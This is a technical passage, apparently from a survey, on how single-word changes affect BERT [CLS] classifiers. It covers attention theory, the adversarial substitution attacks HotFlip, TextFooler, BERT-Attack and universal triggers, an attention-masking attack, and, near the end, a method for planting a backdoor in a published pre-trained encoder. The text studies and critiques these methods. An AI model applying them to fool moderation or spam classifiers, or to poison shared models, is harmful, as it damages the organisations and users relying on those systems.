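ds_i      = (dq_CLS · k_i + q_CLS · dk_i) / √64
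```

These are the same two effects as before, summed over all positions. The formula follows from the derivative of softmax. When the score of position i rises, that position's weight grows at the rate α_i(1 − α_i), and the weight of each other position k shrinks at the rate α_i α_k.

The input gradient collects all of this in one vector per token. It is the derivative of the logit margin with respect to the token's embedding, and software computes it backwards from the decision. Let G_i be the derivative of the margin with respect to the vector at position i, with the layer number in brackets:

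```
G_CLS(12)  = w_A − w_B          (without the pooler)
G_i(12)    = 0                  (for every other position)
G_j(ℓ − 1) = Σ_i [∂h_i(ℓ) / ∂h_j(ℓ − 1)]ᵀ G_i(ℓ)
g_j        = G_j(0)             (the input gradient of token j)
```

One step back from layer 12, every position that [CLS] attends to has a gradient. At each further step back, a position's gradient sums the contributions from all positions in the layer above. The gradient g_j is thus a sum over every route from token j to [CLS], and each route contributes a product of twelve matrices. With a pooler, the starting vector is instead W_poolᵀ[(1 − t²) ⊙ (w_A − w_B)], where t is the pooled vector after tanh and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

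The input gradient gives an estimate of what a replacement will do:

```
change in margin ≈ g_j · (x_j' − x_j)
```

One backward pass produces g_j for all tokens, so this estimate can rank thousands of possible replacements with little compute, and some attack algorithms use it for that. However, it is reliable only for small steps, and the embeddings of two words can be far apart.

The gradient's estimate can be badly wrong, as the worked example shows. The old token's value and the margin are both 0.5, so v_i − output is zero and the score term vanishes. Moving attention among tokens that all have the same value doesn't change the output. The amount of attention matters only once the new token, with value −3, is in place. The gradient therefore predicts a drop of 0.175 however much the score changes, while the actual drop is about 1.80 when the score rises by 3.

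In a single head, both terms of the derivative contain the attention weight α_j. A position with almost no weight therefore has almost no gradient through that head, even though a different word there could receive a high attention score. Similarly, where the pooler's tanh output is close to 1 or −1, its slope is nearly zero, so the gradient through that coordinate is tiny even if a large enough change would reverse its sign. A small input gradient shows that the decision is insensitive to small movements of the embedding, but replacing the word could still change the decision.

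### Hahn's lemma on long texts

In the worked example, the effect of one replacement shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n once the text is long. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that this holds for a transformer with any fixed number of layers. Lemma 5 states that if one symbol of an n-symbol input changes, and it is not the one at the output position, the final vector at the output position changes by at most C/n, where C depends on the model's parameters. Hahn uses the last position as the output, but the proof does not depend on that choice, so it also applies to [CLS].

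The proof begins with a limit on attention weights. With fixed parameters, the vectors inside the model have a maximum length, so every attention score lies between −A and A for some number A. A position gets the most weight when its own score is A and all others are −A:

```
α ≤ e^A / (e^A + (n − 1) e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1)
```

The rest of the argument is an induction over layers. Before layer 1, only the vector at the changed position has moved. Suppose that on entering some layer, the vector at the changed position has moved by at most a constant, and every other vector by at most a constant over n. Each other position gives the changed position an attention weight of order 1/n, so the changed position contributes a shift of order 1/n. The remaining positions also contribute a shift of order 1/n, because their weights add up to at most 1 and their vectors have each moved by order 1/n.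 The feed-forward network and the residual connection can multiply the result only by a constant. The same bounds therefore hold on leaving the layer, with possibly larger constants. Since the number of layers is fixed, the final [CLS] vector moves by at most a constant over n.

The printed proof accounts only for the change in the values and holds the attention weights fixed. The worked example shows that reweighting can have the larger effect, so this leaves a gap, but it can be closed by bounding the change in the weights. In layer 1, the formula for α_j' implies that the total change in a head's weights is at most 2e^(2A)/(n − 1). For later layers, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that this total is at most a constant times the movement of the attending position plus the average movement of all positions. For [CLS], both are of order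 1/n.

### Why one word can still flip the decision

One word can reverse a classifier's decision without contradicting the lemma. The lemma limits how the shift behaves as texts get longer, but BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and at such lengths the constant matters more than the division by n. In Hahn's proof, the constant after L layers is H^L · C^(2L) · D, where H is the number of heads in a layer and C is greater than 4. For BERT-base, with twelve layers of twelve heads, this is more than 10²⁷ times D, so dividing it by 512 leaves no useful limit. Actual shifts are far smaller than this bound. Certified bounds, which a later section covers, need much tighter calculations.

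In a text of 512 tokens, one position can take half of a head's attention if its score is about 6.2 above all the others. In a text of 128 tokens, a gap of 4.8 is enough. Trained models do have gaps like these, as in the heads that Clark and colleagues found attending mostly to the previous token.

A small shift is also enough to change the decision when the margin is small. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) studies an extreme case, a task called PARITY, in which the model must say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the right answer. Repeated negation works in a similar way, since each extra "it is not true that" reverses the meaning. Hahn's lemma implies that a fixed model's confidence on PARITY must fall towards chance as the strings get longer.

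Chiang and Cholak nevertheless constructed a two-layer encoder by hand that reads its answer from [CLS] and is always right, whatever the length. When n, which here includes [CLS], is even, its logit is

```
logit = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²
```

where c is a positive constant in the construction, and the sign is positive if the number of ones is odd. With c = 1 and n = 20, the logit is ±0.0038, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 50.1%. Changing one bit moves the logit by less than 0.01 and still reverses the decision every time. Hahn's lemma limits how far the [CLS] vector moves, and whether that is far enough depends on how close the vector was to the boundary.

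Hahn also cautions that the result does not necessarily reveal a limitation of real language systems, because for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that gets every input up to that length right.

### Log n scaling and layer normalisation

Chiang and Cholak also looked at ways to stop one token's influence from fading, using a simpler task, FIRST, where the answer is the first symbol after [CLS]. Their model gives that symbol a weight of e^c/(e^c + n − 1), the same expression as in the worked example. When they trained transformers on strings with n = 10 and tested them on strings with n = 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing, because attention that was enough to pick out one symbol among ten was spread too thinly over a thousand.

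They propose multiplying all attention scores by ln n before the softmax. A score advantage of 1 then becomes an advantage of ln n, and the favoured token gets a weight of n/(2n − 1), which stays just above one half however long the text is. With this change, models trained on any of the lengths solved FIRST perfectly on strings with n = 1,000. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the model was trained on short sentences and tested on long ones. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

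BERT divides its scores by √64 regardless of length, so it lacks this feature. With it, a replacement with a score advantage of 1 would flip the decision in the worked example at both lengths, with a margin of −1.29 for 20 tokens and −1.25 for 200. That would help a classifier detect one decisive "not" in a long review, but it would also remove the protection that length gives against a single adversarial word. Chiang and Cholak did not test attacks, so this trade-off is only an inference from the formula.

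Layer normalisation can also amplify a small shift, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates. When the coordinates are nearly equal, this division makes tiny differences between them large. The original definition sets no limit on this amplification. Chiang and Cholak show that if a transformer with such layers solves a task, another solves it with arbitrarily high confidence, whatever the input length. Hahn's lemma does not apply here, because it assumes that no component can magnify a change without limit.

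Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. This caps the magnification, so the lemma applies again. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the hand-built models with a positive ε did better than those without layer normalisation, but their confidence still declined as inputs got longer. But the cap can be very high. Hahn and Rofin give a worst-case bound on a transformer's sensitivity that contains the factor 1/ε^(L/2), where L is the number of layers. With twelve layers and an ε of 10⁻⁵, the value Chiang and Cholak used in training, this factor alone is 10³⁰.

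### A 2026 bound for left-to-right models

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved a related bound for left-to-right models. Changing one token other than the last moves the output at the last position by at most

```
constant × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n
```

They also constructed models whose output moves this much, up to a constant factor, so nobody can improve the dependence on n for this type of model in general.

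The extra logarithms come from the restriction on attention in a left-to-right model. The second token can attend to only two positions and the third to only three, so a change to the first token strongly affects its near neighbours. Later tokens then attend to those neighbours as well as to the first token, and each additional layer adds a factor of ln n. In BERT, every position spreads its attention over the whole text, so no such cluster of strongly affected positions forms.

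The theorem therefore doesn't apply as stated to BERT-style encoders, and Qiao and colleagues' model also has no layer normalisation. It is more relevant to classifiers that read the last token of a left-to-right model, as many reward models do. Even there, it is of little use for short texts. With twelve layers, (ln n)¹¹/n increases until n is about 60,000, so the bound begins to tighten only beyond that length.

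### How perturbations grow through BERT's layers

These theorems describe the worst case. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) measured how small edits affect a twelve-layer BERT fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. They replaced single tokens with the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest in direction. For each of 500 reviews, they kept the five replacements that changed the embeddings least, then measured the distance between the hidden states of the original and edited reviews after every layer.

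The average distance grew at every layer except the last, where it fell. The variation between reviews also increased with depth. So an edit chosen to be as small as possible at the input had a larger effect deeper in the encoder. This fits the account above, in which a change at one position spreads to the others and each layer can magnify it. The constant in Hahn's induction also grows with every layer.

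The experiment has important limitations here. Conti and colleagues compared the hidden states of the whole text, not the [CLS] vector, and they did not report how often the decision changed. The replacements counted as least disruptive were mostly of punctuation marks and numbers, which would rarely affect a review's sentiment. They also did not adjust distances for vector length, so a layer with longer vectors would show a larger shift even if the relative change were the same.

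Conti and colleagues attribute the drop in the last layer to fine-tuning, which adapts that layer to the classification task. For each last-layer vector of one negative review, they looked up the vocabulary token with the most similar embedding, and at a large share of positions it was the same irrelevant word, "scenery". If word positions end up with nearly the same vector whatever the input, as this example suggests, edited and original texts will differ less at those positions. The [CLS] vector could still shift more in layer 12 while the average over all positions falls.

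Conti and colleagues also report that replacing rare words causes larger shifts than replacing common ones. They measured these shifts in the embeddings before the first attention layer, where the original and edited texts differ only at the edited position, so the result measures how far a word is from its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. They suggest that common words are more likely to have close substitutes, and that rare words often carry more of the meaning. The measurement supports the point about substitutes, but it cannot show that a rare word has more influence on [CLS].

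Closeness in the embedding space is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning. In their data, the nearest neighbour of "ashamed" is "embarrassed", and the second nearest is "proud". Replacing a word can therefore change the embedding only slightly and still reverse the sentiment.

### Any position can matter, but positions do not matter equally

Every position has a route to [CLS], but some positions matter more than others. How far replacing a word moves the margin depends on how much attention the old and new words receive, how their value vectors differ along the direction that separates the classes, and what later layers do with the change. All three factors vary with the word and the rest of the text. Replacing a comma, for example, may move the [CLS] vector almost entirely in directions that don't affect the margin.

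Hahn and Rofin make this more precise with a measure called sensitivity. For a yes-or-no rule about strings of zeros and ones, a string's sensitivity is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer. The rule's average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n. The text versions in this table are loose analogies.

| Rule | Similar question about a text | Where one change flips the answer | Average sensitivity |
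|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Is the number of negations odd? | At every position, in every string | n |
| MAJORITY | Are there more positive words than negative ones? | At any position on the winning side, if the result is nearly tied | Grows like √n |
| FIRST | Does it open with a certain word? | At the first position only | 1 |
| OR | Does it contain a banned word? | At every position if there is none, or at the only one if there is one | Close to 0 for long strings |

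The OR rule shows why an average can mislead. A random string of 200 bits almost certainly contains many 1s, so no single change affects the answer. But in a string of 200 0s, changing any bit flips the answer. Hahn and Rofin describe an attention head that computes this rule by giving each 1 a score of ln n and each 0 a score of −ln n. If every bit is 0, attention is uniform. If the string contains a single 1, at any position, that bit receives 99.5% of the attention in a 200-bit string. A moderation classifier that looks for slurs would have to behave similarly on a comment that contains none.

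Hahn and Rofin mainly study which rules transformers can learn. They prove that if a rule's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n, as with PARITY, a transformer can represent it only at a very sharp minimum of the loss. For long inputs, even tiny random changes to the parameters then substantially alter the model's outputs. High sensitivity requires either large weights or strong magnification by layer normalisation, and small changes to the parameters usually destroy the magnification. Chiang and Cholak constructed such a solution for PARITY, but training is unlikely to find one or stay there.

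Hahn and Rofin tested this on small encoders trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For PARITY, the minima became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For MAJORITY and FIRST, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed. In another experiment, they gave random labels to all 1,024 strings of ten bits, trained a model on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had it label the rest. The models learned rules that were less sensitive than the random labellings, and models trained on fewer examples learned less sensitive rules.

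Training thus seems to favour classifiers for which most single changes make no difference to the decision. Replacing one word in a long and clearly positive review, for example, usually leaves the decision unchanged. This gives only limited protection against attacks, for two reasons. First, a random string of zeros and ones contains many copies of both symbols, so no single copy can take nearly all of a head's attention, whereas a review may contain a word with no second copy to compete with it. Second, an attacker looks for the position and the word that move the margin most, rather than editing at random.

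## How do word substitutions change the classifier's decision?

To flip a decision, an attacker has to choose which words to replace and with what. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so there are about six million ways to replace a single token in a 200-token review, and far more ways to replace two. Attack algorithms therefore need to find promising replacements with little computation. Some use the model's gradients, which requires a copy of the model. Others only submit texts to the model and use the scores it returns.

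### Gradient-guided substitution

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) ranks every possible replacement with the input-gradient estimate from the previous section, but uses the classifier's loss J instead of the logit margin. J rises as the probability of the correct label falls. For two classes, J = ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so both versions rank the replacements of a given text in the same order. The program makes the replacement with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient on the new text and repeats. It also keeps the ten best partly edited texts at each step, in case the best first edit doesn't lead to a changed decision.

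HotFlip's main target was a character-level classifier for AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. The attack made it misclassify more than 90% of articles with a confidence of at least 0.9. Replacing whole words was much harder, because a replacement can change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words. Against a small convolutional sentiment classifier, one or two replacements produced adversarial examples for 41 texts, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

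In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran word-level HotFlip on a BERT that predicts star ratings for Yelp reviews. The attack succeeded on 71.5% of the reviews and changed 14.9% of the words. They point out that HotFlip on its own lets any word in the vocabulary replace any other, so a high success rate is little evidence that the reviews kept their meaning.

Their own method, SemAttack, optimises the logit margin directly. It adds a perturbation e* to the embeddings and minimises

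```
‖e*‖ + c · max( z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i , −κ )
```

where z_t is the logit of the correct class t. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, κ sets how far below zero to push it, and c weighs that goal against the size of the perturbation. After each step, the program replaces the perturbed embedding with that of the nearest word on a list of permitted substitutes, which can contain typos, dictionary synonyms or words that BERT represents similarly in context. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell from 70.6% to 2.4% with fewer than 5% of the words changed. In one complaint that a shop should hire "experienced" sales staff, changing the word to "skilled" moved the prediction from the most negative rating to the most positive.

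### Query-based substitution

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's scores. It first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the score of the correct label drops:

```
importance(w_i) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w_i)
```

If deleting a word flips the decision, TextFooler adds the new label's gain in score to that word's importance. (A later section covers the use of similar scores to explain decisions.) TextFooler then goes through the words in order of importance, starting with the highest and skipping very common ones such as "the" and "none". For each word, it takes up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It drops those with a different part of speech and those that make the whole text too different from the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. If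 any remaining candidates flip the decision, it uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this two-step plan but uses a second BERT, without fine-tuning, to generate the substitutes. It scores each word's importance by masking the word instead of deleting it. To get candidates, it feeds the text to the second BERT with the original word still visible, because a model given only "I like the [MASK]" could as easily predict "dog" as "cat". For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT's predictions don't separate them from synonyms.

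Li and colleagues ran both attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | After TextFooler (words changed) | After BERT-Attack (words changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment, second sentence attacked) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% (18.5%) | 7.4% (12.4%) |
| AG News (topic) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% (12.8%) | 5.1% (4.1%) |
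| IMDb (sentiment) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% (11.7%) | 15.5% (1.1%) |

BERT-Attack also needed fewer queries than TextFooler, for instance 454 per IMDb review against 1,134. Multiplying the percentage of words changed by the text length gives about one changed word in SNLI, six or seven in AG News and Yelp, and nine or ten in IMDb. The number of changed words grows much more slowly than the length of the text, which suggests that the decision depends mostly on a handful of words even in a long review. Flipping the decision still usually takes several replacements.

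Which words are replaced matters a lot. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, BERT still scored 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 12.5% and 4.0% when the attack chose the positions. The random version still picked the most damaging synonym at each position, so it doesn't measure the effect of harmless rewording.

BERT was also harder to fool than the older models. On IMDb, TextFooler left a convolutional network with 0.0% accuracy, a recurrent one with 0.3% and BERT with 13.6%. The altered texts were fairly specific to the model they targeted. The two older models still correctly classified about 85% of the altered IMDb reviews that fooled BERT.

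Standard fine-tuned BERT was still vulnerable to both attacks in newer tests. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports results on DREAM, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues. TextFooler reduced accuracy from 64.7% to 19.3%, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 3.8%.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

A changed decision is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), by Morris and colleagues, is the standard reference for the objection that many published adversarial texts change the meaning or read badly. It sets out four requirements for adversarial texts, which *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists as semantics (the meaning survives), grammaticality (no new grammatical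 errors), overlap (the characters stay similar) and non-suspicion (nothing looks out of place in context). Keeping the meaning doesn't always keep the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

Some of TextFooler's substitutions clearly fail because they break the grammar or change the meaning. Jin and colleagues list examples in which it replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man and ransom money, and "biking" with "motorcycle" in "a man is biking". In an entailment task, it replaced "kid" with "girl". If the first sentence mentions only a kid, it no longer follows that a girl is running, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

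Human judges checked samples of 100 texts. For SNLI texts that targeted BERT, they gave the original and altered versions the same label 85% of the time, and the average grammar rating fell only from 4.50 to 4.27 out of 5. If every disagreement were a real change of label and BERT's new answer were correct each time, about 13 points of the 85-point drop would disappear, and BERT's accuracy under attack would be roughly 17% instead of 4%. At the rate these judges found, then, real label changes explain only a small part of the drop on SNLI. Agreement was 92% for sentiment, but those texts targeted a recurrent network, not BERT.

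Stricter filtering of the altered texts reduces the accuracy loss much more. Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (*Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, 2025) accepted an altered text only if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to that of the original. With this filter, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy by 8.4 points on AG News and 19.7 on IMDb, and BERT-Attack lowered it by 2.4 and 4.5 points. The drops reported in 2020 were about 80 points on both datasets.

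In the 2025 paper, the table shows the largest drops for TextFooler, but the text describes a different attack, the misspelling-based TextBugger, as the most damaging, so two of the table's columns may be swapped. If so, TextFooler's drops would be even smaller, at 1.9 and 10.3 points. Walkowiak and colleagues also changed how the attacks choose their target words, so the filter may not explain the whole difference from the 2020 results. It probably explains most of it, because the successful adversarial texts for AG News in Jin and colleagues' experiment had an average similarity of only 0.57 (on a different encoder's scale).

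It is hard to say whether 90% is the right threshold, because automatic measures of meaning give conflicting results. On AG News, the TextFooler texts that passed had an average cosine similarity of 97.9%, but an entailment model gave an average probability of only 68.8% that the altered text followed from the original, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The high cosine score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Walkowiak and colleagues used the same encoder to filter the texts and to grade them. Whole-text similarity scores are also lenient on long texts, because one bad substitution in 200 words barely changes the score.

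How much each of the four requirements matters to an attacker depends on the setting. A plagiarist needs grammatical text, while someone posting insults may not care about grammar as long as the target understands them. Misspellings look suspicious but usually leave the meaning intact. In HotFlip's human test, character edits that fooled the classifier every time lowered readers' median accuracy from 87.5% to 85.7%.

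*Breaking BERT* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by Hauser and colleagues for the view that BERT is difficult to attack, then describes BERT-Attack's high success rates. Both can be true if the constraints on how close in meaning a substitute must be differ. BERT is easy to fool with loose synonyms and considerably harder to fool with close ones, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the constraint used.

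### Triggers that work across many inputs

The attacks so far start afresh for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched instead for one short sequence of tokens that pushes any input towards a chosen class. In symbols, they look for the trigger t that minimises

```
average over texts x of  Loss( f(t followed by x), target class )
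```

The search for a trigger uses HotFlip's estimate again, but averages the gradient over a batch of texts. Gradient components that help on one text and hurt on another cancel out, leaving a direction that works for most of them. If the classifier decides from [CLS], the trigger has to move that vector towards the target class by more than the text's margin, whatever the rest of the text contributes. Unlike a backdoor, such a trigger doesn't require tampering with the training.

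On SNLI, triggers cut accuracy on entailment examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. Wallace and colleagues also found that triggers transferred to models they had not been optimised for and exposed shortcuts in the training data, words that happen to be associated with one label.

The evidence on BERT is weaker. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues put three-word triggers in front of texts and excluded words with obvious sentiment. Triggers found with Wallace and colleagues' method succeeded on 16 to 43% of SST-2 sentences when the classifier used BERT's vectors, depending on the network on top, and on 43 to 100% when it used older, context-free word vectors. On AG News, they succeeded at most 4% of the time against BERT's vectors. These classifiers kept BERT frozen and trained another network on its output,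 so the results don't carry over to a fine-tuned [CLS] classifier.

Early triggers were also easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives "zoning tapping fiennes" as an example and notes that simple rules can catch such strings. It aims for triggers that sound natural. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced successful triggers that looked natural to human readers.

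### How far does the [CLS] vector move?

All these methods optimise the loss, the margin or the score of one label, which are all measured at the output. None of their objectives includes a term for the [CLS] vector, which moves only because the output depends on it. The reported measurements leave out the vector too. Jin and colleagues, for example, report accuracy, words changed, queries and similarity, but not how far the vector moves.

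The published scores do imply a minimum. Without the pooler, if the margin for the correct class was m before the attack and the margin for the wrong class is m' afterwards, then

```
‖h' − h‖ ≥ (m + m') / ‖w_A − w_B‖
```

because the fastest way to change the margin is to move straight along w_A − w_B. For a text that goes from 99% for the correct label to 60% for the wrong one, m + m' is about 4.6 + 0.4, or 5.0. With a pooler, the minimum also has to be divided by the largest factor by which W_pool can stretch a vector, since tanh never increases a distance.

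This sets the minimum distance the [CLS] vector must move, but doesn't limit its movement in other directions. An attacked review could end up among ordinary negative reviews or in a region where few normal texts land, and the classifier would give the same output in both cases. The measurements by Conti and colleagues in the previous section don't show which happens, because the team didn't choose its edits with the aim of flipping decisions.

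### Changing attention instead of words

Liong and colleagues altered attention directly instead of changing the words. Each attention head computes a grid of weights, with one cell for each pair of positions. Their method, HackAttend, blocks selected cells before the softmax, so one position can no longer attend to another in that head. It first ranks the layers and heads by how much the correct answer's probability falls when it masks them entirely. Within a head, it ranks the cells by the gradient of the loss, blocks the top 1% and checks whether the model's answer has changed. If not, it moves on to another head.

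In the formula from the previous section, blocking position j changes only the attention weights, not the value vectors. The head's output changes by α_j(r − v_j), where r is the weighted average of the other values.

| Task (fine-tuned BERT-base) | Accuracy before | Correct answers flipped by HackAttend | Flipped by random blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 51.8% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
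| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| DREAM (dialogue questions) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment classification resists the attack because single keywords often determine the label, whereas reasoning tasks depend on attention. Sentence length can't be the main reason. SST-2 sentences are much shorter, so 1% of a grid is only about nine cells, compared with hundreds or thousands on the other tasks, but HackAttend still flipped 92.5% of the correct answers on HellaSwag when a 0.01% limit held it to about 12 cells per grid. Thin margins are another likely cause. A model that gets 40 to 65% of questions right probably scores many of its correct answers only slightly above the alternatives, and the fact that random blocking flipped most of the correct answers supports this explanation.

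HackAttend shows that redistributing attention is enough to reverse some confident-looking decisions, including about a quarter of those on SST-2. It doesn't show that any real text could do this. Replacing a word changes many attention scores at once and can't set one to zero while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. Someone who can edit the attention grid already controls the model and could change its answer directly. Liong and colleagues say they are not proposing a real-world attack.

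### Removing attention heads from toxicity classifiers

If attacks work through particular heads, removing those heads might undo the attacks. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025, revised 2026) tested this on toxicity classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups.

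*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, 2024) describes a gradient-based version of BERT-Attack. The attack shifts a text's embeddings in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, within a fixed limit, and then maps them to the nearest valid tokens. It was run on 7,400 texts per classifier. In one example, replacing "USA" with "us" in a complaint about absurdities in the immigration system changed the classification from non-toxic to toxic.

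The attack succeeded on 5,026 Jigsaw texts for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then ran each model on these texts with its 144 attention heads set to zero one at a time. Removing a single head in BERT's tenth layer raised accuracy by 50.5 points, from 0.06%, and removing one in RoBERTa's seventh layer raised it by 70.4 points, from 0.21%. Removing the same two heads also gave the largest gains on ToxiGen, 23.6 points for BERT and 23.5 for RoBERTa. Removing heads chosen on half of the attacked texts worked equally well on the other half, to within a point.

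The starting accuracy is near zero because the test set contains only texts on which the attack had succeeded, so almost any change to the model can only raise it. The mix of labels is a bigger problem. The Jigsaw sample had 583 toxic comments and 6,817 non-toxic ones, so at least 4,443 of BERT's 5,026 attacked texts were non-toxic comments that the attack had made BERT classify as toxic. A program that labels every comment non-toxic would score at least 88% on those 5,026 texts, more than the 85% BERT reached with its five most vulnerable heads removed. For RoBERTa, the same program would score at least 76%, compared with the model's 71% with one head removed and 77% with five.

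Furniturewala and Zubiaga in fact describe the heads as selective detectors of toxicity, and they varied the share of toxic texts to confirm it. These are their Jigsaw results with the top two heads removed:

| Toxic share of test set | BERT, gain on attacked texts | BERT, loss on clean texts | RoBERTa, gain on attacked texts | RoBERTa, loss on clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.5 | 0.9 | 87.1 | 1.7 |
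| 30% | 51.3 | 5.2 | 67.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 36.4 | 9.6 | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 70% | 22.3 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 36.9 |

The gain falls almost exactly in proportion to the share of non-toxic texts. Extrapolating to a test set of only toxic texts gives a gain of about zero for both models, while extrapolating to only non-toxic texts gives about 74 points for BERT and 97 for RoBERTa. So removing the heads corrects the classification of harmless comments that an attack had made look toxic, but does next to nothing for toxic comments disguised as harmless, which are the main problem for a moderation system.

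The claim that the repair lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points has the same weakness. It comes from the natural mix of comments, where 92% are non-toxic, so missing more of the toxic ones barely lowers accuracy. On balanced data, removing RoBERTa's top head alone lowered accuracy by 11.58 points. Extending the clean columns in the same way suggests that removing two heads makes BERT miss a further 21% of toxic comments and RoBERTa a further 41%. The accuracies on balanced and natural data suggest that RoBERTa originally caught about 63% of toxic comments, so with two heads removed it would catch roughly 21%.

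Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no control with randomly chosen heads. Their ranking of all 144 heads partly makes up for this, since the effect on Jigsaw is concentrated in very few of them. A comparison with raising the score needed to call a comment toxic would be more informative, because that would also flag fewer harmless comments but miss more toxic ones. Zeroing a head also removes its output at every position, so the experiment can't show whether the head acts on [CLS] directly or through the word vectors.

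The ToxiGen effect is smaller but more interesting, because a general shift towards "non-toxic" can't produce it. The same extrapolation gives gains on attacked toxic texts of about 14 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa, and the clean loss never exceeded 2.4 points at any mix. But an attack that stops once the decision flips may leave many texts just across the boundary, where any disturbance could send some of them back, and there is no random-head control to test this. Retraining on attacked examples also worked better on ToxiGen than removing two heads, with accuracy under attack of 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, compared with 29% and 30%.

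The paper also reports that recovery differs by the group a comment mentions. On Jigsaw with BERT, it was 49.7 points for comments about Black people and 57.5 for comments about white people. It was higher still for several religious and disability groups, though some of these had fewer than 30 attacked texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret this as unequal vulnerability built into particular heads. But if only non-toxic comments recover, a group with a larger share of toxic comments among its attacked texts will show less recovery even without such a difference in vulnerability. Separating the two explanations would require holding the toxic share constant across groups.

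## How can a backdoor be planted in the [CLS] vector?

Unlike in the attacks described so far, a backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and then trains the model to react to it. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applies this training directly to the [CLS] vector.

### A poisoned encoder and an unknown task

Most organisations don't pre-train their own encoder but download one from a public site such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it on their own labelled examples. In Shen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker publishes a poisoned encoder there, takes no part in the fine-tuning, and doesn't know the task, the labels or the data. If a company turns the encoder into a spam filter, the attacker can send texts containing the trigger to the filter and see which label it returns.

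The poisoned encoder has the usual architecture, and classifiers built from it are about as accurate on normal text as clean ones, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't expose it. Shen and colleagues uploaded backdoored models to Hugging Face, openly labelled as such, and the company confirmed the threat was serious. The attack also takes little compute. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, poisoned an existing RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

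Earlier backdoors required more knowledge of the victim's task. RIPPLES, which Kurita, Michel and Neubig introduced in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), ties the trigger to a particular label, so the attacker needs labelled data from the victim's task or a related one. It flipped almost 100% of decisions in most sentiment tests, but at best about 60% in spam detection. An attacker who doesn't know the task has no label to target, so Shen and colleagues targeted the [CLS] vector instead.

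### Training towards a fixed vector

The training uses two copies of a pre-trained BERT. One is frozen and serves as a reference, while the other learns the backdoor. Let h_i be the output of the second copy at position i and r_i the output of the reference copy at the same position. MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors. The training minimises

```
ordinary text:   Σ_i MSE(h_i, r_i)                          (all positions)
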